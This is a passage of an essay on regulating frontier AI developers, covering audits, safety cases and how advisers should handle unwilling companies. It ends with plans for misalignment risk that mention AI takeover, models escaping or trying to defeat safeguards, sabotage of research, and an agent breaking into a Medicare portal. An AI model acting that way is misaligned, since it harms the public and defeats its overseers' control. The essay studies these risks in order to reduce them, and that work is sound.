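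Whether a strict rule helps also depends on how the harm arises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without a rule three willing developers each take 90% of the precautions they should and one unwilling developer takes 20%. A strict but incomplete rule brings all four to 60%, because the unwilling one has to improve and the willing ones stop doing anything the rule leaves out. The average falls from 72.5% to 60%, but the worst developer is three times as careful as before. For help with pathogens, where the least careful developer matters most, the rule is a large improvement. For loss of control, where every developer adds to the danger, it could make things worse. Nobody has measured how much a safety law reduces good faith, though in Gujarat, at least, there was little good faith to lose.

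Hume's maxim is a good guide for conduct that a rule can describe and someone can measure, such as reporting an incident within 72 hours or not punishing an employee who complains. But rules about searching for unknown dangers have to leave room for motives better than a knave's. Bowles ends by amending Hume in a similar way, arguing that good policies put selfish motives to public use and also encourage public-spirited ones. His example is the small tax Ireland put on plastic bags in 2002, after which bag use fell by 94% and carrying one became embarrassing.

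### Responsive regulation

If some developers are willing to cooperate and others are not, a regulator could treat them differently. In 1992, the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a way to do this, called responsive regulation. They pictured the regulator's options as a pyramid. At the base, where most cases should end, the regulator persuades and advises. If a company does not respond, the regulator moves up to warnings, then to fines, and at the top suspends or removes the company's licence. When a company begins to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

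Ayres and Braithwaite thought that most companies have public-spirited motives as well as commercial ones, and that a regulator's approach affects which prevail. Punishing every lapse would breed resentment, as in Falk and Kosfeld's experiment, while relying only on persuasion would let the worst companies exploit the regulator. Persuasion, the base of their enforcement pyramid, works because the company knows that penalties will follow if it doesn't comply. On this view, the Haifa centres' mistake was to have only one small penalty, whereas Asnières had several, ending in exclusion.

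To use the pyramid, a regulator has to know whether a company has complied and, if not, whether it was unwilling or unable, because an unwilling company needs a penalty and an unable one needs help. Gujarat's regulator imposed penalties, but under the old audits it could not tell which plants deserved them. The Australian government would have faced the harder problem of telling unwilling from unable when OpenAI was late in reporting the Medicare breach, since the delay could have had either cause. If a regulator guesses wrong and punishes an honest company for reporting late, other companies will learn not to report at all.

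The approach also fails when the upper steps are missing or too drastic to use. CAISI, the American testing centre, has only the bottom step. The European Commission can restrict a model's sale, but companies may doubt that it would restrict one that thousands of European businesses depend on. Suspending a national champion's licence would be at least as hard for a government that wants the company to win. Threatening a fine large enough to hurt, or a ban on one risky use, would be more believable than threatening a total shutdown.

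A regulator learns a company's character through repeated dealings, but a frontier developer may replace a model within weeks. An agency that takes six months to escalate enforcement by one step will penalise a company over a model it has already replaced. Some failures also cannot serve as a first warning because they are irreversible. Once a foreign intelligence service has copied a model's weights, for example, nobody can get them back. The regulator should require every developer, including those it trusts, to prove in advance that its safeguards against such failures work, and keep persuasion for lapses that a company can put right.

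Ayres and Braithwaite also worried that a regulator with so much discretion, working closely with the companies, could be captured by them. They proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator and the power to take action themselves. For AI, this would mean letting outside groups see confidential test results, some of which describe how to cause the harm being tested for. A few vetted organisations could probably see them safely, though someone would have to choose the organisations.

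### Three tools with a willing and an unwilling developer

Safety cases, third-party audits and whistleblower protection would each give a regulator some of the information it needs, but they differ in how much they depend on the developer's motives.

| Tool | With a willing developer | With an unwilling developer |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported safety case | Makes staff find gaps in their own reasoning, and tells the regulator what they know | Produces a persuasive document from favourable tests |
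| Third-party audit | Finds problems the developer has missed | Works only if the developer cannot choose, pay or mislead the auditor |
| Whistleblower protection | Adds little at first, but guards against a change of leadership | Reaches information that the developer is hiding, if some employees are willing to speak |

A safety case is a developer's argument, backed by evidence, that a particular model is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators have long required such cases from nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. Most of Anthropic's recommendations for the industry amount to asking for safety cases, since each developer would have to "argue convincingly" that its AI will not cause a given catastrophe. Safety cases are most useful to a company that wants to know whether its model is safe, because its staff have to write down their assumptions, some of which will turn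 out to be unsupported.

An unwilling developer can write an equally fluent safety case. It can choose which tests to run and how hard to try to break its own model, and a reader may never learn what it left out. In Gujarat, the suspicious sign was that many readings fell just below the limit. METR's figure of 1.97 for Anthropic's speed-up is also just below a threshold, in this case two, but a single reading near a limit is no evidence of dishonesty. Still, the Gujarat checks show that settling such doubts requires someone else to make the same measurement. METR could calculate its figure only because Anthropic had let it see the unredacted report. A law that requires safety cases should therefore also require developers to share the underlying data and let an outsider repeat some of the tests.

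Audits can help a willing developer a great deal, as the outside tests of OpenAI's internal monitoring showed. But an evaluator that needs the company's permission to return the next year has an incentive like that of the Gujarat auditors, even if it charges no fee, because a reputation for leniency would help it get access. Illinois's law will require independent audits from 2028. If developers may choose and pay the auditors, the state should expect some reports to wrongly show that a company barely complies.

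Following the Gujarat reforms, an agency could assign auditors to developers, pay the auditors from a levy on all frontier developers, and have a second team repeat a random sample of their tests without notice. Surprise matters because a plant can run its filters only on the day of a scheduled visit, and a developer could switch on full monitoring only for audit week. Giving evaluators lasting access like an employee's, as Amodei proposed, would make this harder.

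Two parts of the Gujarat design will not transfer easily. The first is the random assignment of auditors. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms to choose from, but far fewer organisations can test a frontier model in depth, so a random draw may be among only three or four, some of whose staff have former colleagues at the company. The second is paying auditors for accuracy. Competent laboratories measuring the same chimney should get similar figures, but competent teams asked whether a model would sabotage its developer's research may honestly disagree, and an auditor paid for agreeing with a second team would learn to guess its answer. For now, accuracy pay would suit narrow questions, such as whether the monitoring covers every training run or whether a stolen password would open the store of model weights. On the larger questions, the agency would do better to publish both teams' answers.

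Whistleblower protection relies least on the developer, because it works through the developer's employees. Hume described a similar check on the British House of Commons, in which members' own interests restrained the interest of the body. The Commons controlled the money and could have taken all power for itself, but he argued that it did not because most members stood to gain from offices that the Crown handed out. Hume added that the Crown also needed help from honest members, and a company's regulator would likewise need help from honest employees. Many employees of frontier developers own shares in the company, so self-interest alone would usually keep them quiet. Legal protection reduces the risk for those who already want to speak.

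A willing developer loses almost nothing under a law that protects whistleblowers. The law does not tell the company how to do its work, so the company has little reason to resent it, and the protection remains if new leaders with other priorities take over. Its weakness is that it works only if someone happens to notice the problem, understands it, and belongs to a group the law covers. Employees also can't report problems that nobody inside has looked for. A developer that wanted to avoid leaks could give each team only a small part of the information, or never run a test that might give alarming results. An auditor can run the tests the company never ran, provided the auditor, not the company, decides what to test.

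## Should an adviser recommend the best action or the best one likely to be taken?

Audits and penalties can partly make up for a developer's unwillingness, but many do not exist yet, and advisers still have to address companies that will probably ignore the best advice. Suppose an adviser believes a company should stop training until it can keep a foreign intelligence service from stealing its model's weights, but is almost sure the company will carry on. The company would agree to store the weights on fewer machines and let outsiders attack its defences. The adviser has to decide whether to recommend the pause or the smaller measures. Moral philosophers have argued about this kind of problem since the 1970s.

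### Professor Procrastinate

A journal invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. The best thing he can do is accept and write the review, which would be better than anyone else's. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, although nothing prevents him. If he declines, the journal will find someone else, who will write a decent review. This is Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's 1986 variation on a case Holly Smith devised in 1978, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019).

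Possibilists think that the professor should accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him. Actualists think that he should decline, because what would actually happen if he declined is better than what would actually happen if he accepted. An AI developer can be in the same position:

| Outcome | The professor | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Accepts and writes the review | Trains a more capable model and finishes its safeguards before anyone uses it |
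| Second | Declines | Does not train the model |
| Worst | Accepts and writes nothing | Trains the model and uses it without the safeguards |

If the developer would start using the model as soon as it was trained, before finishing the safeguards, an actualist would advise against training it. A possibilist would advise the developer to train the model and finish the safeguards. The possibilist expects more of the developer but also permits the dangerous first step, and a company that followed only the advice to train the model would end up with the worst outcome.

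Actualism has the opposite problem, because it seems to excuse the professor for being lazy. Jackson and Pargetter, quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), answered that he ought to say no and also ought to say yes and then write. He cannot do both, but he can still do everything he ought, because his reason for declining is that he would not write after accepting, and that would no longer be true if he accepted and wrote. Until he does, he is failing to do something he should.

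This answer requires rejecting the seemingly obvious principle that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them. Estlund (2014), in *Utopophobia*, gives a good reason to reject it. A surgeon ought to make an incision and sew it up, and the patient's life may depend on it, but a surgeon who is not going to sew it up ought not to make the incision.

Both sides of the dispute treat what the professor would do as settled, but an adviser usually has only a guess. *Probabilism* offers an alternative to both views for people who think free choices leave the future open. If, to use invented numbers, his review is worth 10, somebody else's 6 and no review 0, accepting is better on average when the chance that he will write exceeds 60%. The threshold needs to be much higher for advice about training a dangerous model, because the worst outcome is so much worse than nobody training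 it.

Williams and Freund reasoned like actualists when they preferred that Anthropic openly drop a promise to pause that they never expected it to keep.

### The angry squash player

Another example concerns whether people should imitate an ideal version of themselves or take its advice. A squash player loses badly and is so angry that she wants to hit her opponent in the face with her racquet. A fully rational version of her would walk over and shake hands. But if the actual player walked over, she would be unable to stop herself from hitting her opponent. A rational adviser who knew this would tell her to leave the court and calm down. Michael Smith adapted the case from the philosopher Gary Watson, and Tubert (2016) discusses it in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*.

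An adviser who recommends whatever an excellent AI developer would do makes the same mistake as one who sends the player to shake hands. An excellent developer might let thousands of agents work on its research because it could see what each of them was doing. A developer with poor monitoring should run far fewer until its monitoring improves. Developers can also need different safety practices. A company whose staff trusted its leaders might do without an outside channel for complaints, but a company with secretive leaders badly needs one.

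Unlike the professor, the player cannot do the better thing, which is to shake hands peacefully, so a possibilist can agree that she should leave. The professor is like the unwilling developer, and the player is like the unable one. The possibilist and the actualist disagree only about the unwilling developer.

Smith used the case to explain what it is to have a reason to do something. Johnson (1997), in *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational*, replied that the model based on imitation can easily accommodate Smith's criticisms. Whoever is right about reasons, advisers still have to allow for the limits of the people they advise.

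But an adviser should not take everything about the recipient as given. Tubert uses Bernard Williams's example of a man who wants to drink from a glass of petrol that he thinks is gin. His desire rests on a false belief, so a good adviser corrects the belief. Tubert would hold fixed only the person's capacities and the desires that do not depend on other desires. If a company wants to launch in March because it wrongly believes that a rival will launch in April, its adviser should correct that belief rather than plan around the March date.

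Tubert's account is limited to reasons that depend on what the agent cares about. On this account, a company that cared nothing for the public would have little reason to protect it. Advice on AI safety normally assumes that a company has reason to protect the public whether it cares or not. On that assumption, a developer's indifference affects how to persuade it but not its obligations.

### The case for keeping the ideal in view

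Rawls thought that an ideal gives reform its aim, and A. John Simmons defended this view in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010). The usual analogy is a mountain range in which height represents justice. Someone who always walks uphill may end up on a minor peak, from which every path leads down, so they need to know where the highest peak is to reach it.

A modest improvement in AI regulation could make larger ones harder to achieve. California's SB 53 improved regulation by holding developers to the safety frameworks they write themselves. But a regulator that spends ten years reading company documents may hire people who are good at that, while companies get used to setting their own limits and resist any legal minimum. An adviser who believed that inspectors would eventually have to enter the laboratories would want their training to begin under the first law.

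Estlund defends the ideal on different grounds, arguing that a demanding standard can be correct even if nobody will meet it, because being unlikely to do something is different from being unable to do it. He is very unlikely to dance like a chicken during a lecture, but he could easily do it. Almost everyone tells a wrongful lie at some point, and that doesn't make wrongful lies permissible. "Ought" may imply "can", but it does not imply "is reasonably likely to". A developer can stop a training run by no longer giving it chips, so the prediction that it won't is no evidence against the claim that it should.

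Estlund grants that a standard can demand too much sacrifice to be a real requirement, and a company might make this objection to a pause that would bankrupt it. Because the objection is about cost, the company would need figures to support it, and it would fail for a six-week delay that the company could easily afford.

Estlund also admits that acting on a standard nobody will meet can be disastrous. The best institutions for very good people might have no way for victims to claim compensation, since such schemes encourage people to think selfishly. Removing compensation among people as they are would make things much worse. He therefore separates aspirational theory, about what people ought to do whether or not they will, from concessive theory, about what to do given that they will not. He thinks both are legitimate and neither replaces the other.

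### Doing without an ideal

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued in 2009 that an ideal is neither necessary nor sufficient for making things better. *Against Ideal Guidance* (Wiens 2014) summarizes his argument. We can establish that Mount McKinley is higher than Kilimanjaro without knowing that Everest is the highest mountain. Knowing what perfect justice looks like doesn't help much either, because real societies fall short of it in many ways, and the ideal does not show how to weigh one shortfall against another.

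Much of this applies to developers. A company that lets outsiders test its monitoring is safer than an otherwise identical company that refuses, and we can see this without a theory of the perfectly safe developer. But if one company has good security and poor monitoring, and another has the reverse, we cannot tell which is more dangerous from a description of a company that does both well.

Besides Simmons's reply to Sen about minor peaks, others have replied that an ideal consists of general principles, and that thinking about them can show which comparisons matter. Wiens reports that the philosopher David Schmidtz defends Sen by arguing that there is no such thing as full justice and so no highest peak to aim for. Elsewhere Schmidtz argues that the point is to avoid the low ground. Much AI safety advice is likewise meant to prevent a catastrophe, and people can agree on that while disagreeing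 about what a good future would look like.

Charles Mills made a more political objection in 2005. He thought that theories that start from an imagined society without oppression tend to leave out the history of oppression and the people who suffered, and that they suit people who never had to notice that history. A design for an AI developer can leave things out in the same way. If its designers assume that agents never leave their test environments, it will have no procedure for telling the Australian government that an agent has broken into a Medicare portal, and no plan for anyone harmed.

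Estlund's version of the ideal avoids part of this objection. An aspirational theory requires people to be good rather than assuming they are, and judges a society unjust partly because they are not. So the Medicare breach counts as a failure under the standard "a developer must control its agents," whereas "given that agents are under control, the following procedures are enough" assumes that failure away. The rest of Mills's objection stands, because people who spend their time describing a good company may never investigate what actual companies have done.

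Wiens goes further than Sen and argues that an ideal contributes nothing to working out which principles to aim for. The argument runs as follows:

1. An ideal contains the principles that would be best under certain assumed conditions, for instance that people want to comply with just rules. In practice we want the principles that are best among the arrangements we can achieve.
2. Suppose the assumed conditions match the real ones. The two sets of principles are then the same, but we can know that only by studying the real conditions. Once we have done so, we can work out the best achievable principles directly.
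3. Suppose they do not match. The ideal then helps only if the best achievable arrangement is also the one most like the ideal. To check this, we have to find the best achievable arrangement first.

The argument is sound as far as justification goes, but it compares the ideal with a thorough knowledge of what is achievable. Wiens doubts that anyone can obtain that knowledge, and an adviser to an AI regulator does not have it. In practice, the adviser chooses between an unproven ideal and an incomplete study of the actual companies, and Wiens gives good reasons to spend most of the effort on the companies. Wiens also allows that an ideal may inspire people to pursue reforms, which was much of Dafoe's reason for wanting attractive visions of AI governance.

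### When a step towards the ideal leads down

Gerald Gaus's *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016) asks what the mountains would have to be like for Simmons to be right. In Gaus's model, as Wiens explains in *The Tyranny of a Metaphor* (2017), each possible society has a height, which is how just it is, and a position, which depends on how similar its institutions are to those of other societies. If there is a single peak, like Mount Fuji, walking uphill always leads to the top, and Sen is right that nobody needs an ideal to find the way. An ideal is useful only if the landscape is rugged, with several peaks.

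Scott Page gives a worked example in Cosmos + Taxis' *Symposium on Gerald Gaus's The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2018). A society has to choose a market (M), a bureaucracy (B) or a vote (D) to make decisions in each of ten areas, which gives 59,049 possible arrangements. Suppose that the ideal is known and compare two alternatives with it:

| Arrangement | Areas that differ from the ideal | Justice |
|---|---|---|
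| MMMBBBDDDD (the ideal) | 0 | 100 |
| MMMBBBDDMB | 2 | 80 |
| MMDMMMBBBB | 8 | 90 |

A society that moved from the third arrangement in the table to the second would get much closer to its ideal but become less just, because institutions affect one another. Page points out that the prices a market produces in one area can help a bureaucracy make decisions in another, so replacing the market can make the bureaucracy worse.

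Gaus called this dilemma the Choice. It sets "relatively certain (perhaps large) local improvements in justice" against the pursuit of an ideal that is much less certain. If people knew what the ideal was, the losses on the way to it would be temporary. But they understand only the arrangements close to their own, and when local improvements can lead away from the ideal, so that people need to know what it is, it is also hard to identify. The Niskanen Center's *Political Idealism Leads Us Astray* supports this point from experience. Its writer used to be guided by the ideal of a society without a state, and now thinks that anyone with such an ideal is probably wrong about it, however confident they feel.

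A careful developer that pauses while its rival races can be in the same situation as Page's society. It becomes more like a developer in a safe world, but the world may become more dangerous. Other measures, such as storing the weights on fewer machines or letting outsiders test the monitoring, make things better now and are also part of any plausible ideal. An adviser can recommend them without settling the dispute between Simmons and Sen.

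When a measure involves a loss on the way to something better, the adviser has to ask whether the loss can be reversed. Citizens can vote out a government after five years of bad reforms, but nobody could reverse a catastrophe that happened during a gamble on a better arrangement. Gaus's case against gambling on a distant ideal is therefore stronger for AI than for most politics. But it also counts against racing to develop AI because of the good a careful winner might do, since that is a gamble of the same kind.

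Wiens also warns that using the metaphor means assuming we can already measure height. Advisers on AI agree less about how to measure it than the metaphor implies. Slower development looks like higher ground to someone worried mainly about losing control, and like lower ground to someone who thinks faster medical research will save millions of lives.

### What feasibility means

People call a proposal infeasible for different reasons. Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith proposed in 2012 that feasibility is a relation between an agent, an action, an outcome and a context. The laws of logic, physics and biology rule out some outcomes. Economic, institutional and cultural conditions only make an outcome more or less probable, and feasibility in this sense is the probability that the agent would succeed if it tried.

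An action can be feasible, in the sense that a company would probably succeed if it tried, and still be unlikely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a company will try to pause for three months, and an 80% chance that it would succeed if it tried. The chance of a pause is 8%. Suppose also that the company is 90% likely to try to secure its servers against every foreign intelligence service, but only 10% likely to succeed if it tries. The chance that it secures them is 9%. The two proposals are about equally unlikely to be carried out, but the pause is far more feasible, and the main obstacle to it is the company's unwillingness to try.

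Feasibility also depends on whom the advice addresses. Estlund describes a school that requires a teenager to arrive on time. His parents protest that this is impossible, since he preens in front of the mirror whatever they do. But the school's requirement applies only to the boy, who could easily be punctual even though his parents can't make him. Similarly, a company's board could stop a training run in an afternoon, while its head of safety might be unable to get it stopped in a year of trying. "The company should pause" and "the head of safety should get the company to pause" are therefore different pieces of advice, and the head of safety can fairly reject the second.

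Wiens counts an outcome as feasible if some path could lead there in the foreseeable future, even if nobody could bring it about today. So inability does not always end an obligation. A company that cannot monitor its agents may be obliged to build the monitoring, and a government that cannot judge a safety case may be obliged to hire people who can. An adviser should ask what would have to change and who could change it.

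Advice can change what is feasible. METR helped to devise frontier safety frameworks, and by 2025 twelve companies had published one. A regulator can now ask a developer for its framework and expect to be understood. Advice can also make an option less feasible. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms do what they expect their rivals to do, so a respected adviser who announces that no company will ever slow down may help to make that true. The adviser may still have to say so if the evidence shows it, but should recognize that saying it can affect what companies do.

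### "They will not comply" and "we will not comply"

Enoch (2018), in *Against Utopianism*, accepts Estlund's point but argues that it leaves out most of politics, which always involves more than one agent. Saying "but I'm not going to" doesn't excuse someone who ought to save a drowning child, though one person's unwillingness can change what someone else ought to do. Enoch gives Professor Procrastinate an assistant who answers his letters. The professor still ought to accept the review and write it, but the assistant, knowing that he won't write it, ought to decline.

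An objection about compliance raises two questions, which Enoch puts as "*whose noncompliance* and *whose action*". A developer that says its rivals will not pause is describing circumstances that may change what it ought to do, but one that says it will not itself pause is only announcing what it is going to do. Developers often combine the two claims. "A pause is unrealistic" may mean that rivals would carry on, that the company would, or both, and the adviser should ask which.

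The adviser is in the same position as the assistant. The adviser must take the company's unwillingness as given, so what the adviser ought to say is a separate question from what the company ought to do. An adviser can believe that a company ought to pause, expect it to refuse, and decide to use a one-hour meeting to discuss security. But the adviser would mislead the company by saying that improving its security was all it ought to do.

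Enoch makes the stronger claim that the expected conduct of third parties affects what you should do in exactly the way the weather does. If you are a decent swimmer and a lifeguard is on duty, you may not have to jump in after a drowning child, but you do have to if you know the lifeguard won't. Whether the lifeguard's failure is wrong makes no difference to what you owe the child. Similarly, a developer deciding whether to pause has to consider what its rival will release, but not whether the rival is reckless or merely incompetent. A regulator does need to know which, because it has to choose between penalizing the rival and helping it. This is consistent with Enoch's claim, which covers only third parties, because the rival is not a third party to the regulator dealing with it.

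The lifeguard case also shows that another person's failure can be a reason to do more, although companies nearly always cite a careless rival as a reason to do less. If one AI developer does no research on controlling AI, the others may have to do its share as well. If it hides incidents, they may have to warn the public about that kind of incident.

Liam Murphy objects that this is unfair. He thinks that nobody has to give more to people in need, such as famine victims, than they would have to give if everyone did their part. Enoch replies that the unfairness is between the givers, and that the hungry person is owed help regardless. Murphy limits his view to duties of beneficence that belong to a group, and a company's duty to make its own product safe is not one of these. The view may be a fair defence for a company asked to pay for the whole industry's safety research.

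Valentini concluded from cases such as Sandra's and Jason's that no single principle covers what to do when others fall short. Enoch thinks this one does, because applying it means considering in each case how others' conduct changes what one's own action would achieve. The principle is plausible, but it gives little guidance on its own because those effects are hard to work out.

An exception arises with conditional commitments, which apply only if others do their part. Enoch notes that one party's refusal may lead the others to refuse, which then removes the first party's duty. A developer that weakens its safeguards, sees its rivals do the same and then cites them as the reason has helped to create its own excuse. An adviser should therefore consider who weakened safeguards first and whether the developer tried to get the others to comply.

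### Harder cases

Suppose the chief executive of a frontier developer says, "I would pause tomorrow, but the investors would replace me with somebody who wouldn't." The investors are other people, so their conduct seems to be an outside circumstance, but they are also part of the company. Enoch calls agents who overlap in this way entangled, and thinks little can be said about them in general except that questions about each agent should be kept separate. If the prediction is true, the chief executive can use this excuse, but the company cannot, because its investors' unwillingness is its own.

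Even so, the excuse applies only to the action that the investors would prevent. The chief executive could still put the question to the board in writing, ask for a six-week pause instead of a year-long one, tell the regulator, or resign and explain why. There is also some reason to doubt that the investors would prevent it. Investors in Anthropic have so far accepted a delayed training run and a lost Pentagon contract, and a chief executive who has never asked for a pause does not know how investors would answer. A chief executive also helps choose the investors and decides what to promise them, so demands that look like outside pressure may result from the chief executive's own earlier decision.

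Suppose a company's board means to keep its promise to pause but thinks that whoever runs the company in three years will not. If the company is the same agent under its later managers, it is in Professor Procrastinate's position, and its expected failure does not excuse it. But for the people now in charge, their successors are other agents, and they should plan for what those successors will do. Like the squash player, they could remove the opportunity to do wrong. Before they leave, they could give an outside body the power to refuse a training run. Boards have reason to think about this early, since Inflection AI lost its leadership within months of making its White House commitments.

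American officials say that China would not comply with a limit on AI development, and Chinese officials could say the same of the United States. Each government's excuse may be valid on its own, even though the two could comply together. What each should do alone is a separate question from what they should do jointly. An adviser to only one government has to take the other's conduct largely as given, but an adviser whom both would listen to can recommend joint action and give each some evidence about the other. This is one reason to publish advice in a form that rivals can read.

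### "Do A; if you will not, at least do B"

Estlund's two kinds of theory suggest that an adviser can give an unwilling recipient both the requirement and the next best thing. For example, the adviser could tell a company to stop training until its weights are secure and, if it will not, at least to store them on fewer machines and tell the government that they are at risk. A company that only moves its weights to fewer machines has done something useful but still ought to stop training.

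Estlund sees no general reason to think B will be more popular than A just because it asks for less. Voters who are too lazy to inform themselves may also be too lazy to do whatever an adviser proposes for lazy voters, and a company that will not pause may not want to tell the government about its security either. An adviser should check that the recipient would do B before taking any effort away from A.

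The fallback also changes the recipient's choice. Suppose that A would remove 90% of some risk and B would remove 20%. If the adviser mentions only A, there is a 30% chance that the company does it and a 70% chance that it does nothing, so the advice removes 27% of the risk on average. If the adviser also mentions B, the company has a 60% chance of choosing B. Whether this helps depends on how many of those cases would otherwise have been A:

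| Advice | Chance of A | Chance of B | Average share of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 30% | 0% | 27% |
| A, or at least B; few are tempted away from A | 20% | 60% | 30% |
| A, or at least B; many are tempted away from A | 10% | 60% | 21% |

With these invented numbers, mentioning B is worthwhile if the chance of A stays above about 17%. An adviser who is sure that A has no chance loses nothing by mentioning B, but one who thinks A has a real chance should perhaps wait until the company has refused A.

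Over time, the best action likely to be taken may also become the standard. The escape clause in Anthropic's safety policy began as an exception for emergencies and grew broader, until by 2026 the weaker position was the starting point. Competition and new evidence explain some of this, and nobody planned the sequence, but the company and its critics judged each version against the one before.

An adviser can make this less likely. They can propose an end date for the fallback, after which the company has to justify continuing it. They can insist on a written record that the company declined A, with its reasons, so that a later board does not mistake B for the original recommendation. Above all, they can look for a fallback that makes A easier to achieve later. Admitting outside evaluators is a good one, because rivals could then check on one another. A filter that stops embarrassing answers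 might have the opposite effect if it made the public less worried without making the model much safer.

### The adviser's share of the blame

An adviser who helps a company carry out a second-best plan may also be helping it avoid the best one. For example, a security engineer might think a company should not train its next model at all, but agree to protect the model's weights. If the company would train the model anyway, the engineer makes a bad project less dangerous. But if poor security was the only thing that might have made the board hesitate, the engineer has made the training more likely. The engineer may not be able to tell which is true, and the company has an incentive to say it would have gone ahead anyway.

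Enoch thinks the aim of taking a wrong into account can conflict with the aim of not legitimising it. Enoch's example is a university deciding whether to treat mothers differently from fathers when it awards permanent posts, since mothers usually do an unfair share of the work at home. Allowing for this helps the mothers but may also make the unfair division seem normal. Enoch thinks there is no general way to resolve such conflicts, though the reason not to legitimise a wrong is ultimately the consequences of doing so. Some people would disagree, and would refuse to work on certain projects even if someone less scrupulous then took the job.

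Complicity is a matter of degree, and it depends partly on what the adviser says in public. A consultant who writes that a model is "safe enough" while privately believing that the company should not release it lends the company much more credibility than one who helps with security but also publishes a recommendation to stop. Advisers whose contracts forbid them to publish, or who depend on the company for their income, are less able to dissent publicly, so they should decide before they start what would make them leave.

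### A comparison with harm reduction

Public health workers have long told people to do A, or at least B. Needle exchanges give clean syringes to people who inject drugs, because someone who is not going to stop can at least avoid HIV. A 2004 review for the World Health Organization found strong evidence that such programmes reduce HIV infection and no convincing evidence of serious unintended harm, though critics had feared that they would encourage drug use.

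The comparison only partly supports conditional advice to AI developers. People who inject drugs bear much of the risk themselves, and many are addicted, so they are closer to the squash player than to the professor. A frontier developer imposes most of the risk on others, could stop for a while, and makes money by continuing. It can also advertise the fallback as proof of its responsibility, whereas people who inject drugs rarely advertise their use of clean syringes.

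Low-tar cigarettes are a closer and less encouraging comparison, because a powerful industry was selling the fallback. In 1981 the US Surgeon General, based on the evidence of the time, advised smokers who were unwilling or unable to quit to switch to lower-tar brands, provided that they did not smoke more or smoke differently. Manufacturers marketed these cigarettes to people who worried about their health, some of whom might otherwise have quit. In 2001 the National Cancer Institute concluded that the change in cigarettes had brought no clear public health benefit. The tar figures came from machines that puffed in a fixed way, while smokers who wanted their usual nicotine drew harder or covered the small holes in the filter.

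The mistake was to judge the fallback by a laboratory measurement instead of by its effect on smokers. A company that agrees to a fallback safeguard may similarly report how a model behaves in a standard test, while its customers and staff use the model in other ways. Before recommending the safeguard as a minimum, an adviser needs evidence of how well it works in use, and a way to withdraw the recommendation if it turns out not to work.

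## How do plans for advanced AI change when less political will is assumed?

Several researchers have written separate plans for different amounts of political will, meaning how much cost and effort governments and companies will accept to reduce a risk. This is similar to advising one company to "do A, or at least B", but for the world as a whole. When a plan assumes less political will, safety researchers have less time, and the plan has to address different people.

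### Five plans

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks five plans, one more than the title names, by how much political will they need. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. Misalignment here means that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend and may take control from people.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | What safety work gets |
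|---|---|---|
| A | Governments that cooperate closely across borders | About 10 years, with heavy investment and slow, controlled development |
| B | The US government | A lead of 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | The company's own lead of 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company | A limited share of the company's computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing, so the priority is to create more will |

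Plans C and D both aim at a handoff, in which people let AI systems take over the research. The company in Plan C uses its lead to reach the handoff quickly, even if the arrangement is improvised. The team in Plan D gets what research it can from the company's models and tries to make the handoff plausibly safe.

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are one person's judgements, and there are no past takeovers to check them against. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who later wrote a much fuller Plan A with Greenblatt and others, puts the chance of total catastrophe under that plan at roughly 15%, according to an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). The two were not estimating quite the same thing, but Kokotajlo's figure is about twice Greenblatt's even though they worked on the plan together.

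Greenblatt nevertheless thinks most effort should go to Plans C and D, which are much more dangerous than Plan A. If the risk under Plan A is already 7%, better safety work can reduce it by at most seven percentage points, but there is far more risk to remove when political will is low. Plan A also does no good if nobody adopts it. Greenblatt therefore emphasises the staff and leaders of AI companies, who could carry out Plans C and D without waiting for a government.

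By the same figures, enough added political will to move one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would lower the overall risk by 0.68 points. If Plan D were 30% likely, a safety measure that worked only under Plan D would have to cut the risk under that plan by about 2.3 points to have the same effect. A company engineer has a better chance of achieving that cut than the shift to Plan A, though a diplomat may have a better chance of achieving the shift.

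Even Plan C assumes a lot about the company it advises. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes this as a responsible company in the lead, whose leaders will make large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in 2026 was near the bottom of Greenblatt's range, but no company has yet given up several months because of a danger that had not already appeared.

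Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* idealises the developer further. It describes what an imaginary company called Magma should do if its only aim were to keep AI systems, or a small group of people, from seizing power. The plan assumes ideal motives but a non-ideal world, in which Magma may take dangerous steps when they serve that aim. A company with Magma's motives could learn a lot from the plan, but one that only claimed to have them could use it to justify dangerous steps it took for other reasons.

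### Ten people inside a careless company

Shlegeris (2025), in *Ten people on the inside*, starts from the developer instead of the government. Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, describes four situations that an adviser might face:

- **Safety case.** The developer wants to be able to show that its AIs are safe. Shlegeris usually takes this to mean less than a 1% chance that they escape in their first year of use, and less than 5% if a model tries hard to defeat the safeguards.
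- **Rushed and reasonable.** The developer means well but is in too much of a hurry to work carefully.
- **Rushed and unreasonable.** The developer is bad at safety and will not put much effort into it.
- **Existential war.** The developer's side is fighting an enemy whose victory it considers as bad as an AI takeover, so it accepts much more risk.

People who recommend safety cases usually have the first situation in mind. Shlegeris thinks competition will probably keep developers out of it, though he considers it a useful standard. He worries that too much planning assumes a responsible developer with a substantial lead, so he works out what to do in a version of the third situation, where ten people at a careless company are seriously worried about misalignment and the company occasionally talks about the dangers of AI but does little about misalignment.

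These ten employees can do roughly what a responsible developer would do, but on a very small scale. They can gather evidence of danger to increase the will to act, put some safeguards in place, and do research. Because they have little standing in the company, their safeguards must use few resources and not make anyone else's job harder, or colleagues will remove them. They keep their jobs because the company finds it easier to leave them alone than to fire them.

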